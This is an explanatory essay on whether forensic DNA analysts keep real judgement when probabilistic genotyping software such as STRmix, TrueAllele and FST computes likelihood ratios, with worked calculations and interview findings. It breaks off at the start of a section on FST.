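# Human oversight of automated decision tools: the "just a tool" argument and whether automation changes professional judgement

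## What a DNA analyst does and what the software calculates

A decision tool is software whose output (a number, score, label or recommendation) a person uses in reaching a professional or official decision. A doctor might get a risk score for a patient, a judge a rating for a defendant, and a forensic scientist a number for how strongly a DNA sample supports one account of a crime over another. Experts who work with decision tools often say that the program is just a tool, like a calculator, and that the judgement stays with them. Whether they are right matters for human oversight, which means a person's actual ability to understand, check, correct or reject the output before it takes effect. The question is who is judging when the software does sums that the expert could do and the expert then reports the answer.

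Forensic DNA laboratories are a useful case because people there have argued under oath about whether their software is just a tool. Pullen-Blasnik, Eyal and Weissenbach (2023), in *Is your accuser me, or is it the software?*, interviewed DNA analysts at a large laboratory and read hearings from 2015 to 2022 on whether courts should admit the software's results. They found that analysts sometimes described the software as merely a tool and sometimes as statistical backing they could not do without. Following a sample through the laboratory helps show how both descriptions could seem true to the same people.

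### From the swab to the witness stand

Someone swabs a bloodstain, a door handle or the grip of a gun. An analyst then extracts the DNA from the cells on the swab and measures how much of it is human. The human genome has about three billion chemical letters. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, puts the number that a forensic test examines at a few thousand.

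Those letters sit at about twenty fixed places in the genome, each called a locus (plural loci). At the loci that forensic laboratories use, a short sequence repeats, and people differ in the number of repeats. *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence* (Kaye, 2025), a chapter of a manual for US judges, gives the example of a locus named D16S539, where the repeating sequence is GATA. A person might have five repeats on the chromosome from one parent and eight on the chromosome from the other. Each variant is an allele, so this person's alleles at D16S539 are 5 and 8. Someone who inherits the same allele from both parents has only one kind of allele there.

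A few cells hold too little DNA to detect, so the analyst copies it. The reaction makes millions of copies of each locus and tags them with fluorescent dye. An instrument then draws the copies through a thin tube, where they separate by length, and a camera records the glow as they pass a laser. The result is a graph with a row of peaks. A peak's position shows how long the fragment is, and so which allele it is. Its height is roughly proportional to the amount of copied DNA. Software is needed even at this stage. Lin and Morawitz point out in *Modern Forensic DNA Profile Analysis* that nobody can read the raw signal, so a program has to draw and measure the peaks before an analyst sees anything.

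After these measurements, the analyst interprets the peaks. Butler and colleagues call this step subjective because it rests on the analyst's training and experience, the laboratory's protocols and the context of the case. A strand that slips during copying can produce a false peak, called stutter, typically one repeat away from the true allele. An allele in the sample may produce no visible peak (drop-out), and a stray fragment of DNA, perhaps on a speck of dust, may produce a peak for an allele that none of the contributors has (drop-in). The analyst decides which peaks are alleles, usually disregarding those below a minimum height. Kaye reports general agreement that the analyst should do this before looking at any suspect's profile, because expecting certain alleles may lead the analyst to find them.

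Next, the analyst compares the crime-scene profile with that of a known person and decides whether that person could have contributed DNA to the sample. If so, the analyst attaches a number for the strength of the evidence. The analyst then writes a report and may have to testify as an expert witness if the case goes to trial.

### The likelihood ratio, by hand

That number is usually a likelihood ratio: the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the competing hypothesis is true. In symbols,

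LR = P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)

where E is the evidence, H1 and H2 are the hypotheses, and the bar stands for "given". For a clean sample from one person, pencil and paper will do.

For example, a bloodstain might have two different alleles at one locus, and a suspect might have the same two. In the population, 10% of the copies of this locus are one allele and 20% are the other. H1 is that the suspect left the blood, and H2 is that an unrelated stranger did. Under H1, the laboratory would certainly see these two alleles (leaving aside mistakes), so the top of the fraction is 1. Under H2, the stranger could have inherited the rarer allele from the mother and the more common one from the father, with a chance of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or the other way round, which has the same chance and looks the same on the graph. The bottom of the fraction is therefore 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the likelihood ratio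 is 1 / 0.04 = 25. This means the evidence is 25 times more probable if the suspect left the blood than if a stranger did.

If the alleles at one locus don't help predict those at the next, the ratios multiply. Fifteen loci with the same frequencies, each with a ratio of 25, give 25^15, or about 9 × 10^20. A pocket calculator can do this, but the result depends on the loci being independent and on assumptions about how people choose partners. Kaye notes that British practice is to report no random-match probability (the chance that an unrelated stranger has the same profile) smaller than one in a billion, partly because those assumptions do not hold exactly. Someone therefore still has to judge how far to trust the result, even when anyone can check the arithmetic.

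Somebody also has to decide which explanations to compare, and that choice changes the ratio even though the blood and the peaks stay the same. Suppose the defence is that the suspect's full brother left the blood. A brother inherits the same two alleles a quarter of the time, exactly one of them half the time, and neither a quarter of the time. The chance that he shows the same pair is 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.335. (The 0.15 is the average of 0.1 and 0.2, since the allele he still needs could be either one.) The ratio at one locus falls from 25 to about 3, and over fifteen loci it falls from 9 × 10^20 to about 13 million. If the alternative is an identical twin, the ratio is exactly 1 and the test cannot tell the twins apart.

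It is easy to misread a likelihood ratio of 25 as the probability that the suspect left the blood, or even as the probability that he is guilty. Suppose 10,000 other men could have left it and nothing else singles the suspect out. About 400 of them will have the same pair of alleles, so the chance that he is the source is about 1 in 401. In general, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The odds before come from the rest of the case, which is not for the analyst to assess.

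Lawyers call this confusion the prosecutor's fallacy. Butler and colleagues illustrate it with an example from the forensic scientist Ian Evett: if an animal is a cow, it has four legs, but an animal with four legs is not necessarily a cow. Identifying whose DNA was found also does not establish guilt, because DNA moves from surface to surface, and a man's DNA may be on a gun he never touched.

### Why reading by eye stopped working

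For years analysts read the peaks by eye and, as Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues recount, kept to samples from one or two people. Then the methods became more sensitive, and laboratories began to receive swabs from objects that people had only handled. Such a swab may hold a few dozen cells, while a visible bloodstain may hold hundreds or thousands. With so little DNA to copy, chance strongly affects which alleles show up, and two runs of the same sample can produce different peaks.

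Mixtures add a separate problem, since nobody can sort DNA by owner once it is out of the cells. Kaye works through about the simplest case, in which two people's DNA produces four peaks of equal height at one locus. Any two of the peaks could belong to the first person and the other two to the second, so there are six possible assignments. If one person contributed much more DNA than the other, the tall peaks probably belong together, which makes the peaks easier to assign. But if two people share an allele, or a small peak could be either stutter or a trace of a third person's DNA, the number of possibilities grows quickly, and an analyst who rules out the wrong ones may never find out. Butler and colleagues compare single-person profiles to arithmetic, simple mixtures to algebra, and complex mixtures to calculus.

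An analyst reading by eye also has to decide yes or no on every peak. A peak just over the minimum height is treated as a certain allele and one just under it is ignored, though the two must be almost equally likely to be real. The combined probability of inclusion, a statistic in common use in the United States, made things worse. It gives the share of the population that the alleles in the mixture cannot rule out, and it is valid only if all of every contributor's alleles have appeared. A faint contributor's may not have.

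Butler and colleagues point to two decades of exercises in which laboratories interpreted DNA mixtures and reached widely varying results. Kaye adds that some jurisdictions wrote to convicted people to warn them that old inclusion statistics in their cases might be inaccurate.

Laboratories turned to probabilistic genotyping software, which computes how strongly a DNA sample supports one hypothesis about its contributors over another. A genotype is the pair of alleles a person has at a locus. The program weights each possible set of genotypes by how common it is in the population and how well it would explain the peaks, rather than ruling it in or out. It does this under both hypotheses to get a likelihood ratio. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advised the White House, judged these programs a major improvement on purely subjective reading. According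 to Kaye, it also complained that the studies so far came from the developers and covered only a limited range of mixtures.

### FST, STRmix and TrueAllele

Adele Mitchell developed the Forensic Statistical Tool, or FST, at the New York City Office of Chief Medical Examiner, and analysts there validated it, according to an article about the program, *Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)*. The laboratory's own manual, *Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (NYC Office of Chief Medical Examiner, 2021), goes through every entry the analyst had to make.

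The analyst first decided which peaks were alleles, then uploaded a list of those alleles, without the peak heights, from up to three copying runs of the same sample. Next, the analyst entered the amount of DNA in picograms (trillionths of a gram), from which the program derived the chance of drop-out. They then picked a pair of hypotheses from a menu, for instance the suspect and one unknown person against two unknown people, which also fixed the number of contributors. After indicating in another box whether the main contributor's profile was clear enough to pick out, the analyst loaded the suspect's profile. Small slips could matter. For example, the analyst had to enter 101 for a sample of 100 picograms that had gone through 28 copying cycles, because the program applied its rates for 100 picograms and below only to samples with 31 cycles.

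FST gave an answer immediately for two-person mixtures but could take 10 to 15 minutes for three-person mixtures. The screen showed four likelihood ratios, and the analyst had to report the lowest in wording that the manual prescribed almost word for word. In slides from a talk, the NYC Office of Chief Medical Examiner (2014) described FST as "not an expert system", which seems fair because the peaks had already been read before the program received them. The office did not use FST for clean profiles from one person. The manual prescribed the random-match probability for those, the same kind of calculation that gave the 0.04 above.

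The wording that went with the number deserves some suspicion, because it depended on the scale used. Kaye mentions a federal case, *United States v. Jones*, with a ratio of 1,340 from FST, which is no longer in use. On the New York scale, anything over 1,000 was "very strong support", but on the scale the US Department of Justice adopted in 2018, 1,340 is only "moderate support" and "very strong" starts above one million. With 10,000 other equally plausible candidates and no other evidence, a ratio of 1,340 would leave a suspect with about a 12% chance of having contributed.

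The two most common programs in the United States are STRmix and TrueAllele, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Probabilistic Genotyping Systems for Low-Quality and Mixture Forensic Samples*, an explainer for judges. Both use peak heights. In *People v Wakefield* (2015), a New York court called programs like TrueAllele "fully continuous", in contrast to "semi-continuous" ones, which are based only on which alleles are present. FST was semi-continuous.

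Jo-Anne Bright, John Buckleton and Duncan Taylor developed STRmix, as the STRmix team recalled on the program's tenth anniversary. The organisations behind it are PHF Science, a New Zealand government-owned research institute, and Forensic Science SA in South Australia. The analyst supplies the peaks and their heights, the number of contributors, and settings that each laboratory works out from trials on its own equipment. According to the NYC Office of Chief Medical Examiner's *Internal Validation of STRmix™ v2.7 for Fusion 5C/3500xL Data*, the program gives each possible combination of genotypes a weight and can then compute a likelihood ratio for a particular person's profile.

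Mark Perlin invented TrueAllele, and his company, Cybergenetics, sells it. Cybergenetics' *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a short process in which the laboratory uploads its data files and the computer separates the mixture into genotypes, compares them with those of known people, and produces a "match statistic". TrueAllele needs fewer settings from its users than STRmix does. It has no minimum peak height and does not require values from the laboratory's own trials.

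STRmix and TrueAllele both search by simulation, trying many possible explanations of the peaks and spending more time on those that fit. Because the search is partly random, a second run on the same data will usually give a slightly different ratio.

### Which steps are whose

With all three programs the division of labour is broadly as follows.

| Step | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Swabbing, extraction, copying | People, with laboratory instruments |
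| Turning the raw signal into peaks | Software, before interpretation starts |
| Deciding which peaks are alleles | The analyst with FST; partly or wholly the program with STRmix and TrueAllele |
| Setting the number of contributors | Usually the analyst |
| Choosing the two hypotheses | The analyst |
| Weighting genotypes and computing the ratio | The program |
| Wording the report | The analyst, under the laboratory's rules |
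| Testifying | The analyst |

The program carries out only one step in the table, so an analyst who calls it a tool can point to all the steps before and after it. For a complex mixture, though, that step produces the number in the report, and nobody in the laboratory works through it by hand. The analyst's choices also affect the number. Butler and colleagues insist that people assign likelihood ratios rather than measure them, so no sample has a single true ratio, and different analysts may reach different values from the same evidence even with software.

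The analyst first decides whether to run the program at all. The Federal Judicial Center warns that the software always returns a result, however poor the sample. When a sample holds little information, the ratio should be near 1, but a reader who does not know the scale may mistake a low figure for a confident answer. The NYC Office of Chief Medical Examiner therefore left its analysts to judge whether a faint contributor's peaks were fit for comparison, and told them not to run the sample through FST if the peaks were unfit.

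## The argument that the software is just a tool

Analysts who call their software just a tool are giving the short version of an argument. In full, the "just a tool" argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The software performs only calculations that the expert could do by hand.
2. The expert chooses the inputs and can reject the output.
3. Whoever chooses the inputs and can reject the output controls the judgement.
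4. So the software changes the speed of the work and leaves the judgement as it was.

The profession's own guidance contains a version of this argument. *Guidelines for the Use of Probabilistic Genotyping with Autosomal STR Typing Results* (2025), from SWGDAM, a working group of scientists from public DNA laboratories in the United States and Canada, states that probabilistic genotyping "does not change the steps" that forensic scientists have followed for decades. The analyst works through the sample as before, and at the end uploads the data to a program that helps with interpretation and computes the likelihood ratio. In 2015, SWGDAM had already described such software as a tool to assist the analyst, not to replace human review.

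### What the premises need

The first premise is true only if it makes sense to say that an expert "could" do a sum that would take her a very long time. The second is true only if the expert has a real choice of inputs and some way to recognise a bad output. The third is a claim about what control is, so testing the software cannot establish it. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that doing the same sums much faster does not affect which cases an expert takes on or what she is prepared to report about them.

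All of this holds for a pocket calculator. If an analyst multiplies the fifteen ratios of 25 from the bloodstain example, she knows before she starts that the answer must have more than fifteen digits. If she types 2.5 each time and gets about 930,000, she will see that something is wrong. Any other calculator would give her the same answer, and if the battery dies she can finish on paper. With or without the calculator, she has to decide the hard questions, such as whether a brother might have left the blood. A spreadsheet that adds up four hundred expense claims is similar. The accountant uses her judgement to decide which claims to allow, and she would allow the same ones if she added them up herself.

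The argument can hold even if the expert couldn't do every calculation herself. Navigators used to plot their courses with printed tables of logarithms that other people had computed. A professor whose assistant runs the statistics is still responsible for the conclusions, provided she chose the question, understands the method and would notice an absurd answer. The argument is stronger if it is limited to experts who understand how the program works, have seen it tested on samples with known answers, decide what to use it for, can recognise a bad result, and are free to reject it. It would be odd to deny that such experts are using a tool. Most DNA analysts probably meet all of these conditions when they work with a clean profile from one person.

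The comparison with a calculator fits DNA mixtures less well. The EFF (2021), an American digital-rights group, compares interpreting a mixture to working out whether someone drove on a particular motorway from an incomplete and possibly wrong list of the towns they passed. That takes assumptions as well as arithmetic, and two programs can be built on different assumptions and so, unlike two calculators, give very different results. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* describes a federal criminal case in which STRmix and TrueAllele analysed the same evidence. Both results favoured the hypothesis that the person had not contributed, STRmix's by a factor of 24 and TrueAllele's by between 1.2 million and 16.7 million.

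### Ten analysts at one laboratory

The sociologists Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues studied what happens when a group of experts starts using an algorithm in its work. In 2020 they held video interviews with ten DNA analysts at an unnamed large urban medical examiner's laboratory, who had more than 62 years of combined experience there. The researchers did not have permission to record, so they typed the answers as the analysts talked. They also read ten court opinions about probabilistic genotyping software and interviewed one defence lawyer who specialises in forensic evidence.

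The sample is small and lopsided. The laboratory was among the leaders in adopting the software. The sociologists chose to write a composite "lab's story" instead of following each person, so some of the contradictions they describe may be ordinary disagreements between colleagues. They selected the court opinions for their importance to the controversy. Five of the ten opinions come from New York, two belong to the same case, and six concern FST or TrueAllele, although the analysts talked mostly about STRmix. The sociologists interviewed no prosecutors or developers, and they thank two people from the Legal Aid Society, which defends people who cannot afford a lawyer, for first interesting them in the subject. The interviews are still good evidence that analysts talk in these ways, but they can't show how many do, or whether analysts at a laboratory with different rules would talk the same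 way.

Several of the ten made the "just a tool" argument much as it is stated above. One said "We equate STRmix to being a calculator", and explained that analysts enter something and check whether the result makes sense given the parameters they set. Another compared it to Excel, because the user still has to take in the information and reach a conclusion. A third said analysts could do the calculations by hand, but it would take "thousands of hours". A fourth said that STRmix "doesn't rule in our lab", and a fifth said that the finding is what "the analyst says", whatever the program produces. Some judges have also made the calculator comparison.

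But two analysts at the same laboratory, including the one who mentioned thousands of hours, said that most of its current cases could not be completed without STRmix. This was partly because the laboratory had begun to accept faint, crowded mixtures.

The program had also changed what happened to samples that analysts felt able to read. One analyst recalled that before STRmix, an analyst who thought a person's DNA wasn't in the mixture would exclude that person without running any software. Now the laboratory runs every comparison and uses the likelihood ratio to assess which hypothesis has more support. This is a change in findings, contrary to the argument's conclusion that only the speed would change. It may well be an improvement. In a poster on simple samples, Wandzek (2024) showed that an analyst working by eye could wrongly exclude someone by failing to allow for stutter or drop-in,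 whereas STRmix either allowed for them or flagged a problem for the analyst to investigate.

The analysts had also become bolder. One recalled that when they separated mixtures by hand they "always erred on the side of caution", and said that they now had mathematical backing. Another said that low-level samples were harder to read but that the program gave its users "statistical backing". A senior analyst said this backing became necessary in about 2012, when the FBI's standard guidelines changed. Until then the office had mostly just decided whether a person was included or excluded. Afterwards analysts needed a statistic to report a comparison, and without one had to call the mixture inconclusive.

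Analysts also used the program to settle disagreements. One explained that if two analysts disagreed about a sample, nobody could take offence at the correction "because STRmix said it". Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues quote a description of the program's result as an unbiased opinion that something is "a 98% match". The speaker may have meant one of the percentage weights that STRmix gives to possible genotypes. But a likelihood ratio is not a percentage match, and anyone who read it as one would be close to the prosecutor's fallacy.

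The conclusion is doubtful even if the three premises are true. In practice, nobody would spend thousands of hours on one swab. Without the program, there would be no likelihood ratio for that sample, and the jury would hear that it was inconclusive or not hear about it at all. By making a calculation practical, software can create a finding where there would have been none.

### Re-running the software until it agrees

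When a result looked wrong, the analysts checked whether it made sense scientifically and in the light of experience, then looked at the program's own diagnostic figures. If something failed, they could run the sample again, reconsider the number of contributors, or copy more of the DNA to get more data. In one case, a peak had dropped out and caused a mismatch, so the laboratory repeated the copying and the missing allele appeared.

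In some accounts, the analyst already knew, or felt sure of, the answer. One analyst had a two-person mixture in which one person had clearly left most of the DNA, but STRmix could not find that main contributor. The laboratory's protocol did not allow analysts to separate mixtures by hand, so the analyst consulted a supervisor and the manual, then changed the starting proportions from 50–50 to 90–10, which allowed the program to proceed. Another analyst had a mixture that a person could have separated "very easily, but STRmix could not". This analyst gave the program more time, and added that someone who wasn't paying attention might have accepted the first result.

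NYC OCME's *STRmix v 2.7 Probabilistic Genotyping Software Operating Instructions* (2026) explain that, to change the mixture proportions, the analyst estimates each contributor's share from the peak heights on the graph and enters it, along with a figure for how far the share may vary. The program then penalises any proposed genotype that does not fit those shares. The analyst's reading of the graph therefore becomes an assumption in the calculation, and the result depends on it.

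Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues call this work "repair" and see it as a sign of dependence. The analysts had an answer but could not use it until the program had produced it too. When the interviewers asked why anyone bothered, one analyst replied, "I'm not in charge, I don't know". The senior analyst cited the FBI guidelines as the reason.

The same stories also support the opposite reading. The analysts preferred a different answer from the program's, and theirs prevailed, so they had plenty of control if control means being able to overrule the program.

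The more often an analyst re-runs the program until it agrees with her, the weaker its agreement is as evidence that she is right. Suppose she reads 100 samples, each with two possible answers, and gets 90 right. The program also gets 90 right, and its mistakes are independent of hers. They will agree on about 82 samples and be right about 81 of those, so their agreement is very good evidence. Now suppose she re-runs the other 18 until the program gives her answer. They then agree on all 100, but only 90 are right, the same number she would have got right alone. The reports on the 18 re-run samples look just like the reports on the other 82.

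Actually re-running the software is better than this, since a longer run or a corrected input can remove a genuine fault, and the new result may go against the analyst. *My Results are Unintuitive, Now What?* (Cadenas, 2023) gives an example from a private laboratory in Texas. One person's DNA produced very tall peaks, and the only sign of anyone else was a single allele at one locus. STRmix's first run attributed 6% of the mixture to a second contributor and gave the main contributor genotypes that did not fit the peaks. The laboratory then ran a much longer search, which put the second contributor at 0% and gave sensible genotypes. It reported the second run and noted in the case record why it had set the first one aside. Both runs supported excluding the person of interest.

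The choice of which results to recheck can affect a laboratory's conclusions. *Procedure for Analysis and Interpretation of STR DNA Profiles* (2026), from the Forensic Biology Section of the North Carolina State Crime Laboratory, lists examples of output that an analyst should check. Only one involves a comparison with a known person. In that example, the likelihood ratio is zero at one locus and large at all the others, yet the person's profile looks consistent with the sample. A zero at one locus makes the whole product zero, so the result excludes the person. Checking it is sensible, because a single misread peak could have caused it. But a laboratory that rechecked only surprising exclusions would end up with too few exclusions.

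In its guidelines, SWGDAM says that when several people each get a ratio that supports inclusion, the laboratory should also test them together, because an unexpectedly low joint result may mean that the support for one of them is false. It also tells laboratories to set the number of contributors without considering the suspect's profile, and to have a policy on which records to keep when they run an analysis more than once. With those records, a defence expert can at least see how many attempts there were.

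### Why the analysts gave both accounts

Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues think the analysts talk this way because they expect to be cross-examined. The researchers borrow the phrase "culture of anticipation" from the sociologist Beth Bechky, who found that crime laboratories design nearly every part of their work to survive scrutiny in court. Lawyers can attack from two sides. It helps to point to the software if the lawyer calls the finding one person's subjective opinion, but if the lawyer says the software produced the finding and the witness is only a technician, it helps to say the software is just a tool.

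The US Constitution gives a defendant the right to confront the witnesses against him, and the defence can argue that the real witness is the program. One analyst openly gave this as a reason to stress that analysts make the final decision. "Is your accuser me, or is it the software?" the analyst asked, calling the point something to "hammer home because this is the issue". The analyst also insisted that the point was true. A defence lawyer described how the pressure affected one otherwise personable and competent analyst. She was so afraid of misstating the likelihood ratio that she read the same prepared wording aloud about twenty times, whatever the prosecutor asked her.

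This explanation fits the quotations, but the study could not test it because the sample had no comparison group of people who use similar software and never have to testify. The interviews may also have felt a little like cross-examination, since outsiders were asking employees of a laboratory under legal attack who really made the decisions.

A simpler explanation for some of the quotations is that the two accounts describe different things and may both be true. An analyst in this laboratory might handle three or four cases a day, and a thousand hours is about half a working year. So the person who said that the calculations could be done by hand, but also that most cases could not be completed without STRmix, probably meant the first in principle and the second in practice. The kind of sample also matters, because "just a tool" is a fair description when the software analyses a clean profile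 but not when it analyses a faint mixture of four people's DNA.

The mixture that needed the 90–10 setting was easy, at least to the analyst, but a rule prevented the laboratory from reporting on it without the program. So it isn't enough to say that analysts rely on the software for hard samples and use it as a convenience for easy ones.

The accounts also conflict over whether the analyst or the program makes the final decision. One of the two analysts whom the sociologists cite for the program's "unbiased opinion" also insisted on "the analyst says". If two colleagues disagree and STRmix settles the matter, at least one of them has given up a judgement because of the output. The laboratory may have good reasons to want that, and both colleagues may have agreed to it in advance, but that agreement doesn't make the decision theirs.

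### Does the power to reject amount to control?

The third premise is appealing partly because the analyst signs the report and answers for it under oath, so it is natural to call the judgement hers. But people can be responsible for things they did not control, as a ship's captain is for what happens while he is asleep. An analyst who says "I make the final decision" may be describing the laboratory's rules correctly, but that does not show how much difference she made to the number.

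How often analysts reject the software's output is, by itself, very weak evidence of how well they oversee it. If they reject two outputs in a hundred, the program may have made two errors, both of which they caught, or ten errors, of which they caught only two. Analysts who rarely reject outputs may therefore still be catching every error. Testing whether they would object to a wrong output would require inserting known errors among the real results and counting how many they caught. The interviews contain vivid accounts of errors that analysts caught, but they cannot show how many were missed.

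An analyst's power to reject the software's result is most useful when she can judge that result herself. She can see that a contributor with very high peaks did not leave 50% of the DNA, but she cannot tell whether the right likelihood ratio for a faint fourth contributor is 800 or 80,000. The program could be wrong by a factor of a hundred there, and she would have no reason to object. The Federal Judicial Center warns that the software returns a result for any sample, so a bad result will stand unless a person rejects it.

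The premise is harder to defend where no finding can be reported without the program's number. The Forensic Biology Section's procedure begins by calling interpretation a matter of "professional judgment and expertise". It then requires analysts to run every suitable mixture of two to four people through STRmix, with a likelihood ratio for anyone they cannot exclude. An analyst who distrusts the result can investigate, run it again, or decide that the sample or one of its contributors is inconclusive, but she cannot substitute a ratio she thinks is more accurate. Her power is real but limited, like that of the US Senate, which can reject one nominee for federal judge after another but cannot appoint anyone itself.

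Two homicide cases from Cadenas illustrate this. In the first, the laboratory swabbed a rifle and interpreted the DNA as a mixture from four people. STRmix gave a ratio of about 1.17 quintillion for one suspect and 1.13 trillion for another. But it had matched both suspects to the same contributor, the one who had left 71% of the DNA, and two unrelated people can't both be that contributor. Cadenas, the analyst, suspected that the figures were too high. The laboratory reported them to the court anyway, each with a sentence warning that it "may be overestimated".

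The other case supports premise 3 better. The DNA was on a gun, and the program had matched a mother and her daughter, both victims, to the same contributor. Because the laboratory knew they were related, it ran further calculations that assumed one of them was present and tested for the other. One woman's ratio fell from 6.83 quadrillion to 1.05 trillion, and the other's from 8.52 trillion to 8.42 billion. The analyst could not change the ratios directly, but she could choose a better question for the program to test, which lowered each ratio by a factor of more than a thousand. The laboratory reported the new figures along with the old ones, which kept their warning. If control includes choosing the question, she had a fair amount of it. She also knew that the women were related, and such information is often missing. In the rifle case, nobody knew of any family tie between the suspects.

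A defender of the argument could reply that needing an output doesn't mean giving up control to it. A doctor may be required to order a blood test before diagnosing diabetes and still use her own judgement. This is a good reply when the output is one piece of evidence among several. But the likelihood ratio is itself the conclusion the court wants from the analyst. The analyst is more like a doctor who receives a diagnosis from the laboratory and can only accept it, ask for another test, or tell the patient that she doesn't know.

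The argument also reads as if a single expert chooses the inputs, checks the output and gives evidence. In the laboratory that Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues studied, analysts rotated between stages, nobody took a case from start to finish, and one analyst testified for all the rest. The power to reject output is also divided in some laboratories. NYC OCME lets an analyst lengthen a run or set the mixture proportions only with documented approval from the technical leader or a deputy. For the proportions, the analyst must first try other remedies, then show the leader the odd output and the original peaks. North Carolina also requires written approval for longer runs. In these laboratories, it would be more accurate to say that the institution controls the judgement and the witness controls part of it.

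The defence may have no control over how the software is run. The lawyer in the study recalled a case in which a defence expert disagreed with the laboratory about the number of contributors to a sample, and the laboratory refused to re-run it using the expert's number. This is one side's account. If it is accurate, the laboratory refused an outside expert who disputed an input, though it would have re-run the sample if its own analyst had found the result odd.

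The approval rules make sense, because an analyst who could re-run a sample freely, with any settings, could keep going until she got the number she wanted. But the rules also limit her control over the result. SWGDAM says that probabilistic genotyping can "reduce subjectivity", and it can only do that by stopping analysts from reaching some conclusions they would otherwise have reached. A pocket calculator doesn't make anyone less subjective. The more control the analyst has over the result, the less the program's agreement with her adds as an independent check. A laboratory can choose the balance, for instance by making re-runs easier or harder to approve, but it can't claim the full benefit of both the analyst's control and an independent check for the same number.

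## What it means to say an expert could do the calculation by hand

The first premise of the "just a tool" argument, that the software performs only calculations the expert could do by hand, is ambiguous. People who say an analyst "could" do the calculation may mean any of the following:

- She could work each of the program's formulas with pencil and paper.
- She could work a whole case if it were simple, such as the bloodstain from one person.
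- She could finish this particular case, given thousands of hours and no slips.
- She can check this particular result before she signs the report.

An analyst has control over a result only if she can check it. Anyone who can add could in principle audit a bank one entry at a time, but that doesn't give the bank's customers control over its accounts. People who defend the software can usually show that each formula is ordinary mathematics, but they need a further argument to show that an analyst can tell a right ratio from a wrong one.

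### Two people at one locus

A small DNA mixture shows how far arithmetic can go. Suppose two people's DNA produces four peaks at one locus, for alleles A, B, C and D. The suspect has A and B, which have population frequencies of 10% and 20%. H1 is that the DNA came from the suspect and an unknown person, and H2 is that it came from two unknown people. For simplicity, assume that everyone is unrelated and that there is no stutter, drop-out or drop-in.

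As in Kaye's example, the alleles can be assigned in six ways: AB with CD, AC with BD and AD with BC, each in either order. The program weights each assignment by how probable the observed peak heights would be if that assignment were correct. Let W be the sum of the six weights, and let s be the share of W from the two assignments that pair AB with CD.

Write a, b, c and d for the four population frequencies. Under H2, each assignment has the same genetic probability, 2ab × 2cd = 4abcd, so

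P(E | H2) = 4abcd × W

Under H1, the suspect supplies A and B, so the unknown person must have C and D, which has probability 2cd. The suspect is equally likely to be the first person or the second, so the relevant weight is the average of two assignments, sW / 2. This gives

P(E | H1) = 2cd × sW / 2 = cd × sW

Dividing one by the other removes c, d and W:

LR = s / (4ab) = s / (4 × 0.1 × 0.2) = s / 0.08

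If the expert ignores the heights, all six assignments have equal weight, so s = 1/3 and the ratio is about 4.2. If the heights strongly suggest that A and B belong together, s might be 0.9, making the ratio 11.25. If s is below 0.08, the ratio is below 1, and the locus counts in the suspect's favour even though both his alleles are present.

A calculator can do the division by 0.08, but s comes from a model of how peak heights vary. Suppose the peaks for A and B are tall and those for C and D are short. If one person had A and C, the copying must have heavily favoured one of that person's alleles over the other. How improbable this is depends on how much the model allows heights to vary. A value of 0.9 for s means that the heights are one-eighteenth as probable under each of the two rival pairings as under AB with CD, since 1 / (1 + 2/18) = 0.9. A model that allowed more variation might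 raise that fraction to a quarter, making s 2/3 and the ratio 8.3.

These differences multiply across loci. If the same thing happened at fifteen loci and the program treated each one separately, a ratio of 4.2 at each would give about 2 billion overall, and 11.25 at each would give about 6 quadrillion, roughly three million times as much. The two models that used the heights, and gave 11.25 and 8.3, would differ by a factor of about ninety. Real programs don't treat loci separately, because a person who left most of the DNA should have the taller peaks at every locus. Still, someone who checked every multiplication would find no mistake in either calculation.

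Comparisons of real programs are consistent with this. Butler and colleagues list a comparison of EuroForMix and DNAmixtures, which share a model of peak heights, in which the logarithms of the programs' ratios agreed to eleven decimal places. They also list a 2014 comparison of three programs that, like FST, ignored peak heights. In one example with three contributors, two programs gave ratios of about 2 billion and 1 billion, and the other gave about 10,000. According to *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a review of the field, STRmix and EuroForMix matched to four significant figures on samples from one person, but on mixtures they generally agreed only to within a factor of ten.

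### How random sampling produces the weights

With four contributors and twenty loci, nobody can list every explanation and weigh it, and the program also has to consider how much DNA each person left and how badly it had decayed. The random search that STRmix uses instead is called Markov chain Monte Carlo. Leaving out refinements, it works like this:

1. Start with a guess about everyone's genotype and how much DNA each person left.
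2. Calculate how probable the observed peaks would be if the guess were right.
3. Change the guess slightly at random, and calculate again.
4. If the new guess explains the peaks better, move to it. If it explains them half as well, move to it with probability one half, and if a tenth as well, with probability one tenth. Otherwise stay put and count the old guess again.
5. Repeat this a great many times, discard the early steps, which depend too much on the starting guess, and count how often each set of genotypes came up in the rest.

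Each explanation's weight is its share of that count. The search has to accept some worse guesses for these shares to be correct. Suppose there are only two explanations and one is half as good as the other. The search always accepts a move to the better one and accepts a move back half the time, so in the long run it spends twice as long on the better one.

Repeated runs differ because each takes a different random sample, as two opinion polls do. If the true value of s is 0.9 and a run amounts to 1,000 independent draws, the estimate will usually fall within 0.02 of the truth. One run might give 0.89 and the next 0.91, so the ratio at that locus would be 11.1 or 11.4, a difference that hardly matters. But if the explanation that includes the suspect has a true weight of only one in a thousand, a run of that length might reach it three times or never, and the ratio would be very unreliable.

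An analyst who carried out these steps with dice would therefore get a slightly different answer from the program's, and neither would be wrong. To reproduce the program's answer exactly, she would need the same random numbers, which the computer generates from a starting number called a seed. STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*, the developer's public list of its coding faults, records that early versions calculated the seed by multiplying the day, hour, minute and second. Between midnight and 1 a.m. the hour is zero, so the product was zero and every analysis started in that hour used the same seed. An analyst who ran the same sample twice in that hour to see how much the result varied would presumably have seen no variation.

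### The loci that FST left out

FST should have been the easiest of the three programs to check by hand, because it ignored peak heights and its developers had published the method. A patient analyst could probably have reproduced its answer for a two-person mixture.

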